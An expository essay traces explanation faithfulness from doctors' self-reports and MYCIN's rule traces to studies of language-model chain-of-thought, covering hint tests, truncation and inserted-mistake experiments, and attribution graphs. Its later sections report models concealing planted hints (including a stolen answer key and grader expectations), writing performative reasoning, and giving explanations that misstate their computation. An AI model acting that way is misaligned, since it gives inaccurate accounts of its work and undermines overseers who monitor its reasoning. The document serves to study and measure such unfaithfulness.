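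The doctors were also no better at recognising the weights they had stated: 18 of 30 did so for cholesterol drugs and 12 of 30 for migraine drugs. They may have forgotten what they said, or their stated weights may have been too similar to other doctors'. A stricter test would show each doctor her own weights beside copies with one or two weights changed, so that she couldn't succeed by remembering one unusual habit.

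Another way to test an explanation without using numbers is to see whether someone else can use it. Harries mentions a 1983 study by Ekegren in which participants described their way of judging well enough for others to reproduce their judgements. In a later experiment on rule learning, people who followed others' instructions did better than chance but never as well as the people who gave the instructions. A student who listens carefully to a doctor might learn much of how she judges, even if her 100 points would mislead him.

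### Diagnosis tasks with known probabilities

Nobody knows exactly how strongly each symptom predicts a disease in a hospital, but in the laboratory an experimenter can set the probabilities and watch people learn them. A common version is the weather prediction task, in which participants see one or more of four patterned cards, guess whether they mean rain or sunshine, and then learn the answer. Other versions use symptoms and diseases. No card predicts the weather perfectly, so participants must learn over many trials which cards to trust.

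Gluck, Shohamy and Myers (2002) compared participants' guesses with the patterns that different strategies would produce. Some guesses fitted a strategy of relying on one card, others fitted learning only the trials that showed a single card, and others fitted using all four cards. Participants' descriptions of their strategies were a poor guide to which pattern their guesses fitted.

Lagnado and colleagues (2006) found much better insight when they used finer measures. They asked participants repeatedly during learning how much they relied on each card, and estimated each card's weight in their judgements from a moving window of recent trials. The ratings agreed well with the weights. Someone who starts by using one card and gradually comes to use all four has no single strategy to report at the end, so a general question may make her look less aware than she was.

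The repeated questions may have helped to create the awareness they measured, by prompting participants to think about which cards mattered. Participants could also have given accurate ratings without observing their own judgements. Someone who has learned that the first card is the best predictor can assume that she relies on it most, and she will usually be right. A participant who relies too heavily on a weak card provides a better test. If she correctly estimates how well that card predicts the weather, but rates her reliance on it higher than its predictive value justifies, she must have drawn on something besides her knowledge of the task.

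## What a diagnostic program's log of its rules explains

A researcher can estimate how strongly each symptom affects a doctor's judgements, but can't observe the steps in her reasoning. A program that makes diagnoses by following written rules can record every step. Researchers at Stanford University built one such program, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections and how to treat them. When a user asked for an explanation, MYCIN printed parts of its log. These explanations were traces of the program's steps, so they matched the process much more reliably than a person's recollections do. But one of the researchers found them disappointing when he tried to use them to teach students.

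### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

*Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) describes the problem MYCIN addressed. A blood sample may show bacterial growth within 12 hours, but the laboratory needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify the organism, and the physician often has to choose a drug before then. MYCIN asked about the patient and the samples, then inferred the likely organisms from about 200 rules supplied by medical experts.

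Under one rule, being round and "gram-negative" (a result of a standard laboratory stain) is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that an organism is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which expresses how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. MYCIN reduced it if the conditions were uncertain and weighed it against the results of other rules.

MYCIN used backward chaining, working from a goal back to the facts it needed. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could draw a conclusion about identity and checked their conditions. If it hadn't yet determined whether a condition held, doing so became a new goal, with its own rules to try. When the rules couldn't determine this, it prompted the user for the answer. For facts that usually come from a laboratory, it prompted the user first and tried the rules only if the user didn't know.

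MYCIN's builders didn't intend this procedure to imitate a physician's thinking. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues say that such a program only needs to use knowledge similar to a physician's and reach similar answers. MYCIN's explanations therefore have to match what the program did, whether or not a physician would have done the same.

### Typing WHY and HOW

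During a consultation, MYCIN built a log called a history tree. For each goal, the log held the question that MYCIN had asked or the rules it had tried. It also recorded whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. Scott and colleagues print part of a log, which looks like this in simplified form:

- **Goal:** the identity of the organism
  - **Rule 3** needs the organism's category
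    - **Goal:** the category of the organism
      - **Rule 37** needs to know where the patient caught the infection
        - **Goal:** whether the patient caught it in hospital (question 15)

When MYCIN asked question 15, the user could type WHY instead of answering. The program then looked one level up the tree, found rule 37 and printed it in English. It first listed the conditions it had already established: the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then showed the rest of the rule, which was that if the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there was strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. A second WHY moved up another level and showed that MYCIN needed the category to determine the organism's identity under rule 3.

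HOW moved down the tree instead. When the user asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, MYCIN cited rule 27, which had given that conclusion a certainty of 0.8. When the user asked how it had established the gram stain, MYCIN replied that the user had supplied it in answer to question 11.

Printing every link could be tedious, so Davis and colleagues let users skip some. They measured the information in a rule as −log(certainty factor), which gives 0 for a rule that is true by definition. In base 2, a certainty factor of 0.8 scores about 0.32 and one of 0.5 scores 1. Typing WHY 3 produced an explanation covering about a third of the distance to the top of the tree. Davis and colleagues admit that certainty factors aren't probabilities, so the measure has no formal justification. The shortened explanation was still accurate but less complete.

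MYCIN could also explain what it had not done. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found that only rule 33 could have identified the organism as streptococcus. That rule required a round organism, and this one was already recorded as a rod, so MYCIN had never tried the rule. When asked how it had used the fact about oxygen, it listed three rules that had used the fact and five that had failed because of it. If a rule was missing from the log, MYCIN had not tried it, whereas a physician thinking aloud may consider a disease without mentioning it.

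These answers came only partly from the log. According to Scott and colleagues, MYCIN could not read its own rule interpreter, the code that selected and ran the rules. Programmers had written what they knew about the interpreter into the explanation routines. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating those routines, the log would still have listed the right rules, but MYCIN might have given the wrong reason for not trying one.

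### General questions

MYCIN also answered general questions about medicine without consulting the log. The examples below come from Scott and colleagues.

| Question | What MYCIN printed | Where the answer came from |
|---|---|---|
| How do you treat meningococcal bacteremia (a blood infection)? | Six drugs in order of effectiveness, from penicillin (0.91) to tetracycline (0.4) | Stored facts |
| How do you decide that an organism might be *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*? | The kinds of evidence that the relevant rules generally use, and a list of those rules | Stored rules and a summary of them |
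| Why do you ask whether the patient has a fever of unknown origin? | Rule 180, which uses that fact | Stored rules |
| Why did you rule out streptococcus for organism 1? | Rule 33, and the condition that was false | The rules and the log |

MYCIN would have given the first three answers before it had data on any patient. The third answer shows only how MYCIN could use the fact, although the question sounds like a request for the reason behind a particular step. The answer doesn't show that rule 180 had affected anyone's diagnosis.

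MYCIN treated a question as being about a particular case only if it named something in that case, such as "organism 1". It treated all other questions as general. A doctor explaining a diagnosis to a student has no such test. She may move from recalling what she noticed about the patient to stating what she knows about the disease without either of them noticing.

### An accurate explanation that teaches little

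William Clancey, one of MYCIN's researchers, built a program called GUIDON to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. He had expected to reuse the existing explanations. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reports his surprise at how little they could do for a student, and traces the problem to what the rules left out. One of his examples is rule 535, which has five conditions:

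1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is evidence that the cause is *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

The first three conditions of this rule establish when it is relevant, and only alcoholism is evidence for these particular bacteria. The rule's author included age only so that MYCIN wouldn't ask whether a child was an alcoholic. MYCIN stored all five conditions in the same form, with nothing to show their different purposes. If MYCIN applies the rule and prints it for a student, the explanation is accurate, but the student may conclude that being over 17 makes these bacteria more likely.

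The rule also omits the reason for the order of its conditions. Swapping the first and third would leave the rule logically the same, but MYCIN might then check whether the infection was bacterial before establishing that it was meningitis. The existing order moves from general diagnoses to specific ones, which is a sensible strategy. Forty rules for bacterial meningitis have similar opening conditions, but none states this strategy, so MYCIN could show a student which question came first but could not explain why.

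By contrast, the order in which MYCIN tried the rules for a single goal was arbitrary, because it followed the rules' numbers. Rule 535 is about alcoholism and rule 543 is about steroid drugs, so MYCIN would consider alcoholism first. In one consultation, it asked about brain surgery, then crowded living conditions, then alcoholism. A student would waste time looking for a medical purpose behind this sequence.

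Rule 535 doesn't explain why alcoholism matters either. Clancey wrote a program that supplied such reasons for the 40 meningitis rules. For this one, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes a patient more susceptible to infection. A student who asks "why?" may want a justification like this, which helps them understand the rule, or an account of how MYCIN reached its conclusion. The explanation doesn't provide that account, because MYCIN had used no such argument.

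Clancey notes that researchers often call rules like MYCIN's "compiled" knowledge. Ericsson and Simon used the word for steps that practice had made automatic, but Clancey means mainly that someone could expand a rule into smaller steps. He doubts that the experts had deliberately combined those steps when they wrote the rules. Physicians asked to justify rules they believed and followed often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they consciously took.

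One MYCIN rule, for example, is not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight, because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. This is the same for every child, so a physician can follow the rule without thinking about the reason. An explanation could also describe the chemistry, and Clancey sees no natural limit to the detail. He suggests stopping when the explanation connects with something the listener already accepts, such as that people don't want black teeth.

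A false justification can still help a student. Medical teachers have long said that "bacteria eat glucose", which reminds students that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited this account, but Clancey considers it a useful memory aid.

Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), also at Stanford, agreed that MYCIN's explanations were limited. They found the explanations accurate about part of the reasoning, but noted that a user would have to display all the rules to understand the whole. The rules also often omitted causes because their writers aimed for efficiency. Davis and colleagues had assumed that displaying a rule, or part of the chain of goals, was a reasonable explanation. That assumption works better for specialists, who can supply the missing reasons, than for students. Clancey based his case against it on building a tutor and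 analysing the rules closely, not on an experiment that measured what students learned.

### Adding strategy to the log

Clancey and his colleagues reorganised MYCIN's knowledge in a new program, NEOMYCIN, which kept medical facts separate from the strategy for using them. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a strategy of 30 tasks and 74 "metarules", none of which mentions medicine. A task might be to test a hypothesis, and one of its metarules applies when a finding is strongly associated with that hypothesis. Particular associations, such as the one between fever and infection, are stored with the medical facts.

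One consultation concerned a 42-year-old woman with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN asked whether she had a fever, and the user typed WHY. The program replied that it was trying to decide whether she had an infection, which is strongly associated with fever. Ten questions later, it asked about granulomas, a kind of inflamed tissue, because they would make tuberculosis more likely. Both questions were part of the task of testing a hypothesis, but different metarules prompted them.

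NEOMYCIN could report its strategy because each strategic decision was now a step that it recorded. Whenever it began a task, it logged the hypothesis it was testing and the metarule that had called for the task. It could then describe the step in terms of the patient or as a general principle. When a user asked why it had asked about a patient's recent hospital stay, it replied that it was completing the picture by looking into her medical history.

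Hasling and colleagues found that NEOMYCIN still could not explain some of its actions, because they came from ordinary program code or from medical rules that called one another without going through a task. They therefore rewrote two low-level functions as tasks and metarules. NEOMYCIN could not yet explain why its metarules were in a particular order or what justified them, so part of the gap that Clancey had found in MYCIN remained in the metarules.

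A log can accurately describe what NEOMYCIN did without showing how a physician reasons. *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating A Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy* (Clancey, 1985) presents the program as a model of one physician's diagnostic reasoning in a limited area of medicine. The researchers gave him cases and studied how he handled them and what he said about his reasoning. If they misunderstood him, or he misdescribed his own thinking, the log would correctly list steps that the program took but he did not.

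### Explanations from outside the log

Some of the missing reasons exist only while someone is writing a program. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, tried to preserve them by having one program write another. His system refined abstract goals into a working program, using facts about the subject and principles about what to do. It recorded these refinements and later used them to justify the program's actions. Swartout rebuilt major parts of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which gave advice on a heart drug, and judged the new explanations better.

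If such a system wrote the tetracycline rule, it might start with the fact that the drug discolours growing teeth and the principle that physicians should avoid drugs with undesirable effects. Its record would then contain the reason that MYCIN's rule left out. This record is also a trace, but of how the system wrote the program. Explaining why the program advised against tetracycline for a particular child would also require a log of that consultation.

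In *Reconstructive Explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1989) moved further from the log by treating explanation as a separate problem to solve. They argue that a detailed trace suits the engineers who maintain a program much better than the people who use it. They think an effective explanation must often reorganise the reasoning substantially and add knowledge to support the result. Such an explanation may be clearer, but it need not follow the steps that produced the answer, and it may include reasons that played no part in producing it.

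That may suit a physician who wants to know whether the advice is medically sound, but it does not suit anyone trying to find a mistake. Suppose a typing error made rule 535 apply to patients who are not alcoholics. MYCIN's log would show that it had treated the absence of alcoholism as evidence. A program that built the best medical case for the same bacteria might cite the patient's recent pneumonia instead, and the user would see a convincing argument and never discover the error. Labelling each reason as either used to reach the answer or added to the explanation would reduce this risk, but the labels would have to come from the log.

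### Why the guarantee depends on written rules

MYCIN's explanations were reliable because the same rule served as both an instruction and an explanation. Each rule was a piece of code made from a library of 60 basic parts, and each part had a template for translating it into English. The program ran the code, logged the rule's number and later printed the translation. If a programmer had lowered the certainty factor in rule 27 from 0.8 to 0.5, both the conclusion and the answer to HOW would have changed. MYCIN's reports of the rules it had applied were therefore grounded as well as accurate, as long as the translation and logging code worked.

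This arrangement ensured that MYCIN had applied the rules it cited, but not that those rules were medically correct or that a user would understand why they worked. By contrast, the invented disease program that recited its stored record could give reasons that were medically correct and easy to understand but that it had never used.

A neural network learns its own steps, so it has no written rules to translate. A log of its calculations would be accurate, but it would contain numbers instead of statements such as "the patient is an alcoholic", and anyone who put those numbers into words could misinterpret them.

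The network could learn to produce an explanation in words, but it would generate those words by further calculations that no programmer wrote. Nothing in its design would force the explanation to match the calculations behind the answer. A language model's chain of thought may look like MYCIN's log, but no programmer's instruction makes the model record each step as it takes it.

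## Whether a language model's written reasoning records its steps

MYCIN's log described rules that the program had already run. A language model's chain of thought can both describe the process that leads to the answer and be part of it, because each token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a question about the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. A model typically writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, then adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30. Once it has written "13", it can use that number in the addition, much as a person multiplying 17 by 45 on paper can look back at the partial product 315. Without the written steps, it would have to get from the question to 30 in one pass through its layers, which produces a single token.

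Each token a language model writes depends partly on calculations that it never writes down, and these may determine the answer by themselves. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 might get 30 directly from the question, whatever it writes in between, because the 5-12-13 triangle is common in textbooks. Barez and colleagues describe how a model may write 16 for the third side, then add 13 without comment and reach the right total. Adding 16 would have given 33, so the 13 must have come from something other than the written steps.

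If a user asks for an explanation after a model has answered, that explanation cannot have helped produce the answer. The model can draw on the question, its earlier text and what it has learned about such problems. Barez and colleagues cite a model that described adding two numbers by the method taught in school, when its internal calculations had also used a different method. Researchers can test such explanations against behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ask a model how its answer would change without a certain cue, then remove the cue and compare the prediction with the new answer.

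Developers train reasoning models to write a long reasoning text before giving the user a final answer. The answer may include a short explanation of its own, and it may omit parts of the reasoning.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test the reasoning text by planting a cause and checking whether it appears in the text, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for chains of thought in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their reasoning texts contained detailed justifications for the choice but no mention of the position.

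In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose developers publish the internal numbers so that others can run them. The procedure had four steps:

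1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Judge whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple proportion:

faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose text acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all answers that changed to the hinted option)

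Young tested models on 498 questions with five kinds of written hint. The hint changed the model's answer in about a third of attempts, or 10,276 cases, and the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these (69.7%). The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had reported. Young doesn't claim that the model had improved. He used more explicit hints and may have applied broader criteria for an acknowledgement, and the company may have updated the model between the two studies.

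The measured rate depends heavily on those criteria. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 texts in three ways. A search for telltale phrases, such as "the professor suggested", gave a rate of 74.4%. Sending the texts without such phrases to a panel of three language models raised it to 82.6%. The main figure, 69.7%, came from using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each text treated the hint as a reason for the answer.

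| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
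| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |

The two methods differ most on the professor hint. A model might report the professor's view, write that it will work the problem out independently, and then give the professor's answer. Its text mentions the hint without stating that the answer depended on it. The phrases and panel alone counted 883 texts as acknowledging the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 alone counted two.

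The ranking of models also depended on the method. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first, with 98.9%, when judged by phrases and panel, but seventh, with 68.3%, when judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The rise from 25% or 39% in 2025 to about 70% in 2026 therefore can't show that newer models give better accounts of how they reached their answers.

The procedure also assumes that the hint caused every counted change of answer. A model that is about equally likely to give either of two answers may switch after any change in the wording, just as some students would have said "Tide" without learning the word pair. If the hint's content had no effect, a text that omits it is correct. Repeating each question with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint would show how often the answer changes without it.

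The subject of a hint also seems to affect whether the text mentions it. Claude Sonnet 4 found acknowledgements most often for hints that involved a stolen answer key or the grader. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A high acknowledgement rate for suspicious hints is therefore weak evidence that a text would mention an ordinary influence.

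A rough keyword count found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement in their final answers. The prompt could also explain the difference, because it asked the models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask for their reasons. In either case, a person who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

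### Cutting and altering the text

Hint tests check whether a model's written reasoning mentions a cause of its answer, but not whether the model used that reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model uses its reasoning by changing the text. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a model with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), whose chains of thought averaged four sentences.

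They cut each chain after every sentence in turn, starting with no text at all, and made the model answer from what was left. They then plotted how often this early answer matched the original one against the proportion of the chain that remained. Their measure is the area between this curve and the 100% line:

area over the curve = average of (1 − share of matching answers), over all cutting points

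The area would be 0 if the model gave the same answer no matter how little text it had. A larger area means the answer depended more on the text.

In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. One question said that 30% of an imaginary population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, and asked what percentage of the whole population have at least four. The model had correctly worked out 0.24 × 0.3 = 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the answer options, and chose 4.67%.

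| Questions | Area, text cut short | Area, mistake inserted | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the algebra problems, the model's answer after writing the full chain differed from its answer with no text more than 60% of the time. On the school science questions the two rarely differed, so the model would usually have given the same answer without the chain. On the logic questions, the text affected the answers but raised accuracy by only about one point.

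Lanham and colleagues also tested whether writing out its reasoning helps the model for reasons unrelated to what the words mean. Extra tokens give the model more calculation before it answers, so the researchers replaced the chain with rows of dots, but this didn't raise accuracy. The wording might also carry information that a human reader can't see, so they had another model paraphrase the chain, and accuracy stayed about the same. These results support the view that this model used the ordinary meaning of its text. They may not hold for every model, and Pfau and colleagues later showed that filler tokens can serve as hidden steps of calculation.

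If changing the written reasoning changes the answer, the reasoning helped to produce the answer, but it may still not explain where each of its own sentences came from. In the television problem, the answer depended on the written 24%, but the test can't show why the model multiplied. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's internal process to check the written reasoning against.

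### Where in the text the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied the cutting test sentence by sentence to the much longer chains of three newer models. After each sentence, they made the model answer and recorded its confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its preferred answer. They then looked for the largest jump:

jump at sentence i = (confidence after sentence i) − (confidence after sentence i − 1)

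Suppose the confidence is 0.20 with no text, then 0.25, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.96 after successive sentences. The third sentence produces the largest jump, 0.65, and is called the commitment boundary. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. This model reached the boundary after 43–68% of the text, depending on the questions, and Google's gemma-4-26B reached it after 13–23%.

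Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often favoured one answer for a while and then replaced it, which suggests it was using the text to work out the problem. After the boundary, it often wrote that it was rechecking or doubting its answer, but the answer stayed the same. Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the process without affecting it.

They checked this on a set of hard mathematics problems by changing some of the numbers in the text. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed half the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

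"Epiphenomenal" seems too strong for the last result, because altering the later text did change the answer in 28% of runs. A check that finds no error should leave the answer unchanged, so an unaltered check's lack of effect doesn't prove that the model wasn't really checking. Similarly, a doctor who diagnoses shingles keeps her diagnosis when a laboratory test confirms it. To tell whether a model is really checking its answer, a researcher has to see what it does when a check finds an error.

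The comparison also covers only some of the model's behaviour. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model answered correctly without any text, and those where the full text raised its confidence by less than 0.5. They did this to study how text leads to an answer, so their results provide little evidence of how often it does.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) demonstrates a more basic problem with tests that alter the text. It used school arithmetic problems with worked solutions that ended in a line stating the answer. Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered one small model's accuracy by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed the answer line first. The model had mostly been copying the stated answer, so the original test located that line, not the step where the calculation happened.

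Garcia also gave models correct working followed by a line stating the wrong answer. Accuracy fell to nearly zero in models with about 7 billion parameters, because they repeated the wrong answer. One model with 14 billion parameters repeated it 30% of the time, and one with 32 billion about 1% of the time, so the problem may be small for the largest current models. The models were reading solutions supplied with the problems, and they might treat their own text differently.

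Cutting a chain short is similarly ambiguous as a test, because it removes information as well as reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) rewarded models during training for answers that change under these tests. Models rewarded for sensitivity to cuts wrote shorter and less informative chains, so their answers from partial text were closer to guesses. Models rewarded for sensitivity to inserted mistakes explored less and corrected themselves less. In both cases, test scores could rise while the texts became worse accounts of how to reach the answer.

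### Why harder tasks put more into the text

A model needs its chain of thought only when it can't answer a question at once and must keep partial results somewhere. Lanham and colleagues tested this with sums of 2 to 16 numbers and found that writing out the reasoning changed the answer less often on easier sums and in larger models. On seven of their eight sets of multiple-choice questions, it also changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter one. How much a model relies on written reasoning therefore depends on how hard the task is for that model. As models improve, they may stop relying on written steps that earlier models needed.

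Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its reasoning:

- They stopped the model and made it answer.
- They used a probe, a small program that they had trained to predict the answer from the model's activations.
- They gave the partial text to another language model, which said what answer the text had reached, or that it had not reached one.

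On MMLU questions, which mostly call for recalling facts, the probe and the forced answers were accurate early on, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved more gradually and at closer rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and that of the reader of the text. A value near 0 means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model arrived at it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the reader of its text lagged noticeably behind the probe even on hard questions.

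They call reasoning performative when it continues as if the question were open after the model has become confident. That label may not fit some texts. The reader could decline to name an answer, while a model that had to answer at once could only give its best guess. A text that keeps weighing the options may accurately describe the model checking a guess, even if the check almost never changes it. But the text would still mislead someone who took it as a record of how the model first reached the answer.

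Passages in these texts where the model backtracked or announced a sudden realisation occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe also detected large shifts. Such a passage therefore suggests that the model was uncertain at some point, but it does not show when, because Boppana and colleagues could not consistently match the passages to the shifts in time.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) supports the link with task difficulty. Its truncation test found signs of empty steps on tasks with simple answers, but none on GPQA Diamond or a set of competition mathematics problems. Scalena and colleagues found that model family mattered more than the task, so a user can't judge from difficulty alone how far to rely on a model's written reasoning.

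A model may need to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem and still skip steps. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined chains of reasoning that reached answers through plainly illogical steps, without any planted hint. In a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its own chains in which people had confirmed such an error. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of these errors. But the model also flagged 40 of its other 56 chains, so it may have caught all 13 largely because it called most chains illogical.

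### Omission or false account

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests don't distinguish an unfaithful text from an incomplete one. A text that doesn't mention the hint may still describe other parts of the process correctly.

They repeated the hint test on three small models and found, like earlier researchers, that at least 80% of the texts did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then replaced each of these texts with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did. Where the answer changed, the text had helped to produce it even though it left out the hint.

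The hint may also affect the answer through the written reasoning. Suppose a model would normally choose C, but a sentence about a professor leads it to write several points in favour of B, which then lead it to choose B. Zaman and Srivastava report that unmentioned hints had part of their influence in this way. The text would then describe the last stage of the process correctly but omit what started it, much like the shopper who said that one of four identical pairs of stockings seemed the best.

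Their other argument is that a model may mention the hint if it gets more chances. They generated up to 128 texts for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k texts would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of texts whose answer changed to the hinted one, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n. With the professor hint, one model reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. Extra texts made little difference when the hint was attached data or black squares beside an option.

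This is weaker support than it seems, because a user normally reads only one text. If 16 of 128 texts mention the hint, a single text has a 12.5% chance of mentioning it, but the formula gives about a 90% chance that at least one of 16 texts does. A model can therefore score 0.9 while omitting the hint from seven out of eight texts. The result does show that the model can produce the missing information, which would be useful to a researcher who can generate many texts.

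Barez and colleagues call a text faithful only if it includes every critical cause, so by their definition a text that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful. To that extent, the two sides disagree about what "faithful" means. A reader deciding whether to trust answer B needs to know about the professor's hint, even if the rest of the text is accurate, but someone looking for a faulty step in the reasoning may still be able to use the text.

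A model's written reasoning can misstate its steps as well as omit them. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which a model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that used an intermediate value of 0.8 and ended in 4. An analysis of its internal states showed that it had worked in the opposite order, starting from the 4 to find an intermediate value that would produce it.

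No one could have found this mismatch from the text alone. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to detect such cases by reading the model's internal state at every token it writes and training a classifier to find where the text differs from the model's computation.

Barez and colleagues, who include a researcher at Google DeepMind, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025. In 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI, the central claims depended on treating the chain of thought as an account of how the model reached its answer. The researchers still recommend using chains of thought to monitor models, but want anyone who presents them as explanations to test them first.

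The same tests could be run on diagnosis. A researcher could describe a patient with a one-sided rash, add that a senior colleague suspects an allergy, and see whether the model changes its diagnosis and mentions the colleague. Cutting the reasoning short would show when the model settled on a diagnosis. In a textbook case of shingles, it would probably do so before writing anything, so its reasoning might only list the typical symptoms. If it had to calculate a drug dose from the patient's weight and kidney function, the written reasoning would be more likely to include the steps it used.

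## What a language model computes silently, and which part of it can be reported

Cutting or altering a model's written reasoning can show whether the text affects the answer, but not what the model calculates between one token and the next. Researchers at Anthropic have studied these silent calculations by diagramming the steps behind individual answers and by looking for the part of the internal state that the model could put into words if asked.

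### Two routes to one sum

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the internal steps that lead from a prompt to the next token. The method has five steps:

1. Train a second network to imitate the calculations in the model's layers, using "features" that each tend to stand for something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6.
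2. Run the prompt and record which features become active.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.
4. Remove the weakest links and group features with similar meanings.
5. Suppress or strengthen some of the features in the original model, and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

The graph for 36 + 59 contained parallel routes. One estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. Another found only the last digit, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. The routes met in later layers, and the model answered 95.

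The two routes together can determine the sum even when neither can alone. If the rough route only narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the other route gives a last digit of 5, then 95 is the only number that fits. The model can reach it without carrying anything from the ones to the tens.

When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, and it does give 95. The graph shows the model combining the 6 and the 9, which resembles the first step, but it shows no carrying. The explanation also omits the model's estimate of the answer's size.

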